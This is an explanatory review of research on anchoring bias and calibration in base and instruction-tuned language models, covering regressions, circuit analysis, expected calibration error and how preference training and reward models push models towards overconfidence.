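An anchor pulls a judgment towards a known number, so researchers can measure both how far a model's answer moves and whether it moves towards the anchor. Two studies from the University of Maryland make both measurements on matched base and tuned models, using irrelevant sentences like the one about the slot machine. In these studies, answers from tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters usually move further than those from their base versions, but less reliably towards the anchor.

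### Certainty, accuracy and resistance

Owusu and Feldman tested base, instruction-tuned and distilled versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The distilled versions were trained on responses from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The 50 questions and their anchors came from a database of anchoring experiments on people. Each model answered every question without an anchor, after a low anchor and after a high anchor. For the question about Gandhi's age, the anchors were 64 and 79, and the nine candidate answers were 64, 67, 70, 72, 74, 76, 77, 78 and 79.

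Certainty is the highest probability the model gives to any candidate answer before it sees an anchor. Accuracy is measured as an error, which is the distance between the model's expected answer and the truth, divided by the truth. The size of an anchor's effect is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities with and without it. Suppose a model gives the correct age, 78, a probability of 0.60 and each of the other eight candidate ages 0.05. Its certainty is 0.60, its expected answer is 75.75 and its error is 2.9%. If "The slot machine stopped on 64" raises the probability of 64 to 0.08 at the expense of the other candidates, the total variation distance is 0.03.

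Owusu and Feldman fitted regressions to 600 shifts (six models, 50 questions and two anchors). An increase of one standard deviation in certainty was associated with a shift that was smaller by 0.037, or by 0.052 if each model and question had its own baseline. Error made no clear difference once the regression included certainty (p = 0.48 and p = 0.74). Models that were confidently wrong resisted anchors about as well as models that were confidently right. The main findings also held on a larger set of 99 questions.

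Anchoring shifts fell more steeply with certainty in post-trained models than in base models. For each standard deviation increase in certainty, the shift fell by 0.084 in instruction-tuned models and 0.066 in distilled models. In base models it fell by 0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Separate regressions for each model give less uniform results. Instruction tuning changed the coefficient from −0.023 to −0.084 in Qwen but barely changed it in Llama (−0.055 to −0.053). Distilled Qwen had the weakest association (−0.017). I would put little weight on these figures.

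Each regression gives every question its own baseline, but a model has only one certainty score per question. The baselines can therefore absorb the whole effect of certainty, so the data can't determine the coefficient on certainty.

### How much of this is arithmetic

The same pull toward an anchor shifts a concentrated distribution less than a spread-out one, so some link between certainty and resistance to anchoring is inevitable. Suppose the anchor is one of the eight less likely candidates, which share the remaining probability equally, and the slot machine adds a fixed amount to the anchor's log-odds.

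| Certainty | Anchor's starting probability | Shift with a pull of 0.5 | Shift with a pull of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.232 |
| 0.60 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.141 |
| 0.90 | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.041 |

A constant pull would cause the same shifts whether or not the favourite answer was correct, so it would produce both main findings, that certainty predicts resistance and that accuracy doesn't.

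A stronger pull could also produce the steeper link. As certainty rises from 0.20 to 0.90, the shift falls by 0.047 with the weaker pull and by 0.191 with the stronger one. If tuning made the pull stronger, as sharpening does, the slope would steepen even though certainty gave no extra protection. Owusu and Feldman suggest that post-training may affect how a model uses its confidence, but a regression on total variation distance can't distinguish that effect from a stronger pull. A regression on the change in log-odds could, because a constant pull would give a slope of zero.

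The accuracy result has another weakness: the nine candidate answers limit how wrong a model can appear. A model that knew nothing about Gandhi and gave every candidate the same probability would have an expected answer of 73 and an error of only 6.4%, while a model certain of 64 would have an error of 17.9%. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence a model has, and the lack of a link between accuracy and resistance is weaker evidence against a steadier credence than it first seems.

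Both base models moved towards the anchor on at least 92% of questions. After instruction tuning, Llama's rate fell to 64% for low anchors and 78% for high ones, and Qwen's fell to 50% for low anchors, which is what chance would produce, and 86% for high ones. The distilled models ranged from 74% to 92%. Some of the movement that didn't depend on the anchor's value may be a reaction to the slot-machine sentence itself, which the prompt without an anchor left out.

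### Larger shifts in less consistent directions

In a follow-up, Owusu and colleagues kept the sentence in the control prompt and replaced only the number with the strings of Xs described earlier. They turned 100 questions from the same database into multiple-choice questions with nine options and compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same Llama and Qwen models.

They measured the shift in the expected answer as a fraction of the range from the lowest option to the highest. They also measured how far the log-odds of the correct option against the anchor option fell. These log-odds are the difference between the two options' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

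| | Llama base | Llama tuned | Qwen base | Qwen tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in expected answer, low anchor | −0.035 | −0.063 | −0.112 | −0.141 |
| Shift in expected answer, high anchor | +0.042 | +0.023 | +0.134 | +0.202 |
| Fall in log-odds, low anchor | 0.12 | 0.78 | 1.28 | 3.69 |
| Fall in log-odds, high anchor | 0.31 | 1.41 | 2.29 | 7.10 |
| Total variation distance, low anchor | 0.061 | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.369 |
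| Total variation distance, high anchor | 0.097 | 0.160 | 0.261 | 0.442 |
| Questions on which both anchors pull as expected | 85% | 58% | 93% | 66% |

Tuning made anchoring worse on most of these measures. In Qwen, a high anchor cut the odds of the correct option relative to the anchor option by a factor of about 10 before tuning and about 1,200 after. But the share of questions on which the low anchor lowered the expected answer and the high anchor raised it fell from 93% to 66%.

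The average shift can rise after tuning even though fewer questions shift in the expected direction, if a few questions shift a lot. Suppose a high anchor shifts a base model's expected answer by 0.12, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.14 on four questions, and the tuned model's by 0.50, 0.40, −0.05 and −0.05. The average rises from 0.13 to 0.20, but the number of questions that shift in the expected direction falls from four to two.

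The log-odds can also fall sharply on a question where the expected answer moves away from the anchor. For example, a tuned model might be almost sure that Gandhi died at 78. Suppose a low anchor raises the probability of 64 from 0.0001 to 0.001, while an unrelated fluctuation raises the probability of 79 from 0.02 to 0.04. The log-odds of 78 against 64 fall by 2.3, but the expected age rises slightly because 79 gained more probability. In the data, the two measures agreed less after tuning in three of the four comparisons. For high anchors in Llama, their rank correlation dropped from 0.75 to 0.18.

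Sharpening makes the comparison even harder. It multiplies the fall in log-odds by a fixed factor, but its effect on probabilities depends on how close the model was to even odds. Suppose an anchor lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by 1 on two questions, from 2 to 1 on the first and from 0.5 to −0.5 on the second. The probability falls by 0.15 on the first and 0.24 on the second. If sharpening triples the log-odds, the falls become 0.04 and 0.64. The average fall is larger, and nearly all of it comes from the second question.

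Qwen's results look partly like sharpening. After tuning, its log-odds fell 2.9 times as far as before with low anchors and 3.1 times as far with high ones, which is close to a single scaling factor. Llama's ratios were further apart, at 6.5 and 4.5. To confirm sharpening, we would also need to know whether the starting log-odds grew by the same factor.

But sharpening probably isn't the whole explanation. With two options it never reverses the direction of a shift, and with nine it probably wouldn't do so often enough to take Qwen from 93% to 66%. The first and third measures in the table also suggest that something else changed. The shift in the expected answer can't exceed the total variation distance, and would equal it only if all the moving probability went from one end of the range to the other. In base Qwen, the shift was 57% of that maximum for low anchors and 51% for high ones.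 After tuning, it was 38% and 46%. In Llama, it fell from 57% and 43% to 41% and 14%. Much of the extra movement in tuned models therefore didn't go towards the anchor.

The number of options also matters. With only two, tuned Qwen moved as expected under both anchors on 2% of questions, compared with 27% for base Qwen, and a high anchor lowered the tuned model's expected answer by 0.421 of the range. Owusu and colleagues regard short lists as unstable and chose nine options partly because anchoring was most consistent there. That choice is sensible for studying how anchoring works inside a model, but the 66% and 93% were measured with nine options and may not hold for other formats.

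### Anchoring circuits in base and tuned models

To find out where the anchor acts, Owusu and colleagues treated each model as a network. Its parts are attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. An edge is a path from one part to another, and a circuit is a set of edges that accounts for a particular behaviour. They looked for the circuit behind the fall in log-odds as follows:

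1. Run the model on the prompt with Xs and on the prompt with the anchor, and record what each part computes.
2. For every edge, estimate how much the log-odds would change if that edge carried its value from the anchored run. The estimate multiplies the difference between the two values by the gradient, the rate at which the log-odds respond to a small change. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts makes it more accurate.
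3. Rank the edges by this estimate and keep the top few per cent.
4. Run the prompt with Xs again, leaving the chosen edges alone but giving all the others their anchored values.

If the chosen edges carry the effect, protecting them should preserve the answer. Suppose the log-odds are 3 with Xs and 1 with the anchor. If they are 2.8 in the final run, the circuit has preserved 1.8 of the 2-point gap, so its faithfulness is 0.9. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the final log-odds are above 3.

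Ranking edges worked much better than ranking whole components, so anchoring seems to depend more on particular connections than on a few "biased" components. Within a model, low and high anchors acted in almost exactly the same layers and shared 66 to 71% of their top 5% of edges. The base and tuned versions of a model shared 64 to 66% of theirs. Two random sets of that size would share about 5%.

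About a third of the edges differ between the base and tuned models' circuits, so tuning did more than rescale the final logits. Rescaling alone would have increased every edge's score by the same factor and left the two circuits identical. Still, the difference looks modest, because switching from a low anchor to a high one in the same model replaces almost as many edges.

The researchers also tested each circuit outside the setting where they found it, because one model's circuit may not work in another even if the two models' circuits share edges. The table gives faithfulness with 5% of edges.

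| Model and anchor tested | Own circuit | Same model, opposite anchor | Other version, same anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen tuned, low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Llama base, low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama tuned, low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Qwen base, high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen tuned, high | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama base, high | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
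| Llama tuned, high | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Low-anchor circuits often transferred badly between base and tuned models, while most high-anchor circuits transferred fairly well. Some of the tuned models' circuits were also unreliable for the opposite anchor in the same model. Over the full range of circuit sizes, however, circuits from the other version did about as well as a model's own, averaging 0.90 to 0.99 compared with 0.92 to 0.97, while random edges averaged about 0.3. Tuning therefore seems to change which connections matter most within a largely shared pathway. This fits badly with pure sharpening, but it doesn't show that tuning taught the models to cancel the anchor, and their behaviour suggests it didn't.

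### Larger models and reasoning

The Maryland studies cover only models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tests 11 tuned models of very different sizes on SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions written with the help of DeepSeek-R1. In 60 questions, the model first says whether the answer is higher or lower than a related number, then gives an estimate. The other 40 begin with an irrelevant number. One mentions 514 notifications on a phone before asking how many centimetres the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter.

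For related anchors, the measure is the difference between a model's median answers after high and low anchors, divided by the difference between the anchors. A question counts as anchored if this ratio is above 0.4 and the difference between the answers is statistically significant. For irrelevant numbers, the answer must change by more than 20% on average, and the difference must also be significant.

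| Model | Anchored by related numbers | Anchored by irrelevant numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 58.6% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.0% | 34.2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 38.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 33.3% | 5.0% |
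| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

Some of the steep decline for irrelevant numbers may be a decline in noise, because the relative change ignores direction and the models sampled their answers at random. A model that answered 50 or 150 with equal probability would have an average relative change of 67% between two sets of answers, even without an anchor. Such a model would then need only a small systematic difference between the sets to count as anchored. The decline for related numbers is much smaller, perhaps because asking whether a quantity is above 2,500 normally suggests that 2,500 is a reasonable guess.

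The two reasoning models were among the least anchored, but they are also very large, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. In a better test, which compared each model with itself, Huang and colleagues told two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to set their own criteria for an answer, reason briefly and then answer again. With related anchors, this brief reasoning reduced the share of anchored questions from 38.3% to 19.0% in Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% in Qwen. With irrelevant numbers, the share rose from 29.0% to 33.3% in Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% in Qwen.

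They also found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where the model's answer wasn't anchored. They interpret this as other information diluting the anchor, but the model could equally have left the anchor out because it could answer the question without it.

Their evidence about the model's internals comes from ten questions put to the tuned Llama-3.1-8B. They added noise to the important words in a prompt, then restored the model's original internal values for one word and layer at a time to see how far its output recovered. Restoring the anchor's values made a difference only before the middle layers, so they conclude that anchoring is shallow. But once the values at later words carry information about the number, restoring it at its original position would do little, so the test may show where the model reads the anchor rather than where the anchor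 changes the answer. The circuits that Owusu and colleagues identified are also concentrated in early layers for Llama, but in middle and late layers for Qwen, so anchoring is not shallow in every model.

Other studies suggest that anchoring doesn't always fade with size. *Anchors in the Machine* tested six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. It measured the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% after anchors 55 points apart. Most shifts were towards the anchor, but their size varied widely. The study also estimated how much the anchor contributed to each answer's log-probability, by adding it to every combination of the other parts of the prompt. The three largest models, Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B, ranked highest on a score combining both measures. That score is higher when the two measures agree, so it doesn't rank models by bias alone. Still, a very weak model may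 show little anchoring because it makes little use of the numbers in its prompt.

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o differed in the direction of the hints in 151 of 162 comparisons. This shows that the anchoring was consistent, but not how large it was. Following a hint isn't necessarily a mistake if the hint contains real information.

### The same number as noise and as evidence

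*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) separates these cases by changing only the stated source of the number. The experiment used 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. The anchors were 1.5 times the true answer and the true answer divided by 1.5. The prompt attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator in one condition and to a reliable reference source in the other.

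The anchoring index is the difference between the logarithms of the model's two estimates, divided by the difference between the logarithms of the two anchors. It is 0 if the model ignores the anchors and 1 if it gives them as its estimates. If the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and about 67, and estimates of 110 and 95 give an index of 0.18.

The index for a random number should be 0. A reliable source is evidence, so an uncertain model should move its estimate towards the source's number. If it gives equal weight to the source and its own estimate, it should end up halfway between them on the logarithmic scale, for an index of 0.5. A model that reasons well should therefore respond only to the reliable source, and one that had learned to disregard every number would fail this test.

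The table gives results for single-number answers, with 95% intervals. The last column gives the share of 20 unanchored pilot answers that showed the model already knew the truth.

| Model | Random number | Reliable source | Already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) | 70% |
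| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) | 15% |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 clearly responded only to the reliable source, and Gemini with low reasoning showed the same pattern more weakly. With high reasoning, Gemini barely responded to either source. That may be reasonable, because a model that can answer correctly on its own should ignore a source that is wrong by half. The intervals for the last two models are too wide to support a conclusion.

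Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates and averaged them, which narrowed the intervals for these two models. The index for gpt-oss-120b was then 0.20 for random numbers and 0.28 for the reliable source, so there was little sign that the model responded differently to them. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-8B were 0.34 and 0.60, but the 0.34 was still very uncertain.

A model that responds selectively can still respond too strongly. If GPT-6.1 Sol knew 80% of the answers and deferred to the source only on the rest, its average index should be at most about 0.2, even if it fully adopted the source's number. The actual average was 0.43. The pilot used different questions, so this calculation is rough, but the model probably gave up some correct answers because the prompt described a wrong number as reliable. Passing this test shows that a model distinguishes evidence from noise, but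 not that it gives the evidence the right weight.

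## Preference training and more extreme confidence

In Qwen2.5-7B, tuning roughly tripled the effect of anchors on the log-odds, which is what sharpening by a factor of three would do. But sharpening should affect a model's confidence on every question, with or without an anchor. Calibration studies can help check this because they measure both confidence and accuracy.

### Calibration and its error

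A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of all N answers:

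ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose a model answers 60 two-option questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 54 right, and another 40 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right. Its ECE is zero. If training then triples all the log-odds, the two confidences become 0.999 and 0.77. The answers stay the same, so accuracy is still 78%, but the ECE rises to 0.13.

More evidence would normally raise both confidence and accuracy, so a rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy suggests sharpening. A rise in ECE is a weaker sign of sharpening, because ECE also rises if accuracy falls while confidence stays the same, and sharpening can lower ECE in a model that starts out underconfident.

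### Before and after post-training

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem back to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which found that the model was well calibrated before post-training but poorly calibrated afterward. Outsiders couldn't investigate the cause because GPT-4 is a closed model.

He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, compared open Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their tuned versions. The tuned models had a higher ECE at every size. The accuracy gap shrank or reversed as the models grew, but the calibration gap remained.

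He et al. also noted that learning the answer format can be mistaken for sharpening. Training that only taught a base model to reply with a letter would raise its raw confidence in an answer, but not its confidence normalised over the answer letters. Five worked examples in the prompt also teach the format. With them, the base models were well calibrated but the tuned models stayed overconfident, so tuning had changed more than the format.

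*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) provides more direct evidence from three matched pairs. It measures entropy, scaled so that 0 means all the probability is on one option and 1 means an even split. The table gives the MMLU results before and after tuning.

| Model | Accuracy | Entropy | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8% → 71.7% | 0.43 → 0.13 | 4.4% → 21.3% | 40.8% → 29.8% |
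| Mistral-7B | 59.6% → 59.7% | 0.68 → 0.33 | 1.2% → 22.3% | 36.6% → 35.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1% → 68.4% | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.5% → 5.9% | 16.6% → 23.7% |

On a four-option question, an entropy of 0.43 corresponds to a probability of about 0.85 for the favourite if the other options share the rest equally. An entropy of 0.13 corresponds to about 0.97. Across three benchmarks, entropy fell and the ECE of token probabilities rose in all nine comparisons. Accuracy on MMLU barely changed for Qwen and Mistral, so extra evidence is unlikely to have caused these changes.

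Sharpening alone would also leave every answer unchanged. On 1,200 commonsense questions, the base and tuned versions of Qwen gave the same answer to at least 1,104, and those of Llama to at least 1,065. For Mistral the figure was only 904, and its accuracy rose by 12 points, so tuning did more than sharpen that model.

Stated confidence also rose in all nine comparisons, but its expected calibration error (ECE) fell in six of them. For example, the base Llama model stated an average confidence of 49% on easy science questions but got 82% of them right. The tuned version's average stated confidence of 90% was closer to the truth.

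The effect extends to languages absent from the tuning data. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three base models on two instruction datasets and tested them in 42 languages. Entropy fell and ECE rose in all six combinations. The largest rise in ECE was from 0.051 to 0.317 (Gemma2-2B), and the smallest was from 0.041 to 0.053 (Mistral-7B). In Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, confidence rose without any gain in accuracy, so new evidence is unlikely to explain the increase.

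A second benchmark, with up to ten options and 29 languages, gave less consistent results. After tuning, Mistral's ECE fell and Llama's entropy rose. The base Llama was already highly overconfident on this benchmark, with low entropy and 19% accuracy, so tuning had little room to lower its entropy further.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested five pairs of base and tuned models on 22,267 factual questions without answer options. They counted wrong answers whose average token probability was at least 0.95. Tuned models gave 10 to 35 times as many of these as their base versions. In Mistral-7B, for example, the count rose from 97 to 1,366. The ratios are large partly because base models rarely reach 0.95, but even among answers that did, the share that was wrong rose from 3–4% to 11–26%. The tuned models were also 8 to 11 points less accurate overall, so sharpening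 can't be the only cause of the increase.

Some of the increase came from the chat template. The tuned Mistral made 1,630 of these confident errors with the template and 864 without it, compared with 63 for the base model. Huang, Li and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights explain most of the increase. That is roughly true for Mistral, where 51% of the increase remained without the template, but only 34% remained for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Llama-3-8B. The counts also depend heavily on the set-up. Qwen3-8B made 924 confident errors with its template in this test and 1,768 in the main comparison.

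Temperature scaling roughly tests how much of the miscalibration comes from sharpening. It divides all the logits by one constant, chosen on held-out questions, which reverses any sharpening by a common factor. Xiao and colleagues applied it to four post-trained models. It removed 42 to 60% of the ECE on questions like those used to choose the constant, and 12 to 74% on a different benchmark, so a common factor explains much of the error but not all of it. The original errors of 0.14 to 0.20 aren't typical, because Xiao and colleagues chose these models for their poor calibration. They note that the official Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated.

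### When calibration seems to improve

In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) found cases in which ECE fell after tuning, including Llama-3-8B on MMLU's humanities subjects and OLMo-7B on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. They use "internal confidence" to mean token probabilities, and their answer to the title's question depends on how they measure both error and confidence.

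ECE measures calibration only for the option a model rates most likely, while static calibration error (SCE) covers every option. Suppose a model always gives four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0, and they are correct 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the time. The ECE is zero, but the SCE is not, because the second option's probability is too high. In the cases where ECE had improved, SCE rose or barely changed.

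Oh and Hwang also measured confidence in three ways. When they summed the log-probabilities of each option's text, SCE generally rose after tuning. When they used only the least probable token in each text, SCE fell by 1 to 6% for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on two benchmarks. When they used the option letters, SCE rose for every model on every task. They conclude that tuning harms calibration under the strictest conditions, by which they mean SCE with option letters.

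They prefer letters because the texts of different options often overlap, which is a reasonable concern. But letters also introduce label bias, and tuned models have probably had more practice at replying with them. The result is good evidence that tuning disturbs the probabilities of letters, but weaker evidence about the model's credence in the answers those letters stand for.

### Separating preference training from supervised tuning

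Most chat models have gone through both supervised tuning and preference training, so comparing them with their base versions can't show which one matters. The multilingual experiment used only supervised tuning, so supervised tuning alone is enough to make a model overconfident. Part of the reason is the training target, which gives the next token in the example a probability of 1 and every other token 0. When Huang, Lu and colleagues replaced 10% of this target with an even split across all tokens, a method called label smoothing, Gemma2-2B's ECE fell from 0.317 to 0.044 and its accuracy barely changed.

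Preference training seems to make confidence even more extreme. He et al. examined checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Llama and found that each training stage raised confidence, regardless of its effect on accuracy. Huang, Li et al. report a similar sequence for a Llama 3.1 8B lineage, in which supervised tuning reduced entropy and DPO then widened the gaps between logits.

The DPO objective gives a reason to expect this. Its loss on a pair of responses is −ln σ(m), where σ converts log-odds to a probability and m measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 when m is 1, 0.05 when m is 3 and 0.007 when m is 5, so increasing m always lowers the loss. If 70% of people would prefer the chosen response but the dataset records only one vote, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the model moves past 70%. Xiao and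 colleagues call the result preference collapse.

Huang, Li and colleagues capped the score gap between preferred and rejected responses during DPO, with a tighter cap where the model was uncertain. In Mistral-7B, this reduced confident errors by up to 35% compared with standard DPO. The result is the best evidence that the preference objective itself causes some of the overconfidence.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained three versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on identical data, one with supervised tuning, one with reinforcement learning and one with DPO. Supervised tuning reduced the ECE to 0.034, while the other two methods left confidence extreme. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that supervised tuning can correct overconfidence, but it does not show that the other methods caused it. The supervised data covered the same tasks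 as the test, whereas the multilingual study used general instructions. This may be why supervised tuning helped here but hurt in the multilingual study.

For reasoning models, it also matters when confidence is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it reasoned, but its confidence in completed reasoning was the most useful for picking out reliable answers.

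### How rewards can favour confidence

Preference training could also make a model sound more confident because people dislike hedging and reward models score it lower. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched preference datasets for hedges such as "I'm not sure" and emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases appeared in 2.95% of rejected responses and 2.72% of chosen ones, so annotators were mildly biased against hedging but did not favour emphasis.

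The bias is much stronger in reward models. Zhou and colleagues tested one on answers about capital cities. Its average score was 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to existing responses. When two copies of the same response had different confidence scores, the reward model ArmoRM gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score 97% of the time for good responses and 87% of the time for bad ones. It rewarded a bad response more than a good one in 8% of pairs without confidence scores, but in 59% when the bad response had a high score and the good one a low score.

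Newer reward models have the same fault. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five, including some of the best available, and all of them scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. Hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

Training passes these preferences on to the language model. In the standard theory behind RLHF and DPO, the ideal result of training changes the log-odds between two responses by the difference in their rewards, r₁ − r₂, divided by a constant β:

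new log-odds = old log-odds + (r₁ − r₂)/β

Suppose a model hedges half of its answers, the reward for a direct answer is 1 higher than for a hedged one, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.5. Preference training then raises the log-odds of a direct answer from 0 to 2, so the model hedges only 12% of the time. If the reward gap is the same for right and wrong answers, both kinds sound more confident, but the model is no more accurate.

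The equation adds to the log-odds, whereas sharpening multiplies them, so preference training amounts to sharpening only if the reward gap is roughly proportional to the log-odds the model already had. That could happen if the responses a model already gives higher probability are usually the better ones.

Measurements of the trained models only partly support this account. Zhou and colleagues found that the base and supervised versions of GPT-3 used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF version did the opposite. Leng and colleagues found that stated confidence clustered near the top of the scale after preference training. They also describe RLHF as worsening calibration. In their main results, it raised the ECE of stated confidence in 8 of 12 comparisons for Mistral-7B but lowered it in 9 of 12 for Llama3-8B.

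Llama's results on mathematics with written reasoning show how this can happen. RLHF raised accuracy from 55% to 74% and reduced the ECE from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, these figures imply that its average stated confidence was about 98.5% before RLHF and 99.6% after it, so supervised tuning had left RLHF almost no room to raise confidence further.

Leng and colleagues provide clearer evidence by retraining reward models to prefer high confidence scores on good responses and low scores on bad ones. On the same prompts, RLHF with the retrained reward models produced a lower ECE than RLHF with the originals in all 24 comparisons. How a reward model scores confidence can therefore affect the confidence a language model states. This doesn't explain why the probability of an option letter becomes more extreme. A more likely cause is that DPO sets no limit on the gap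 between preferred and rejected responses.

### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether the chat template affects a model's confidence. To separate the template's effect from that of tuning, they first measured ECE on MMLU under three conditions.

| Model | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
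|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The first two columns use the same prompt with different weights, so the average increase of 13.1 percentage points comes from tuning. The last two use the same weights, and the template adds another 2.7 points, though the template prompt also words the instruction slightly differently. No base model received the template, so we can't tell whether it would also affect an untuned model. In each family, the larger tuned model was better calibrated than the smaller one.

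In the main experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident they were that it was correct. The answer appeared either in the user's message or in the model's previous turn. In both cases the researchers inserted the answer themselves and used each of the four options in turn, so the model hadn't chosen it and three-quarters of the answers were wrong. They measured confidence as the probability of the word "true", as a percentage the model stated, and on a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

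| Model | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| Average | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |

All 18 differences were statistically significant. Calibration was also worse, with average ECE 9.8, 17.9 and 26.1 points higher on the three measures. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. They also found it in mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without options, where confidence increased by an average of 7.5 to 19.6 points. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the increases were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

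Only one of the four options can be correct, so a coherent model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, they added up to between 135% and 243% when the user gave the answer, and between 198% and 315% when it appeared as the model's own. When confidence was measured as the probability of "true", the average for an option rose from about 0.34 in the first case to 0.50 in the second, an increase of roughly 0.65 in log-odds.

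Whether the bias shrinks with scale depends on the measure. In all three families, the probability of "true" moved less in the larger model. The stated percentage moved less in the larger Llama model but much more in the larger Qwen and Gemma models. The percentage prompt also asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the wording may account for some of that difference.

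Ownership is a prompt-induced bias in this experiment because the position of the inserted answer is unrelated to whether it is correct. In normal use, it would be less clearly a bias, because a model's earlier answer is some evidence of what the model knows. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models rely on such answers for that reason. If so, the mistake in this experiment would resemble anchoring on a number that looks informative but isn't.

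This result is compatible with the finding by Gupta and colleagues that tuned models often adopt a user's wrong suggestion. They compared a suggestion with no suggestion, while this result comes from comparing two sources of the same answer. A user's suggestion could raise a model's confidence and still have less effect than an answer in the model's own turn.

Chat training is a plausible source of ownership bias, since it teaches the model which turns are its own. The experiment can't confirm this, because it included no base models. Researchers could give a base model a plain transcript with named speakers, then repeat the test on versions of the same model saved after supervised tuning and after DPO.

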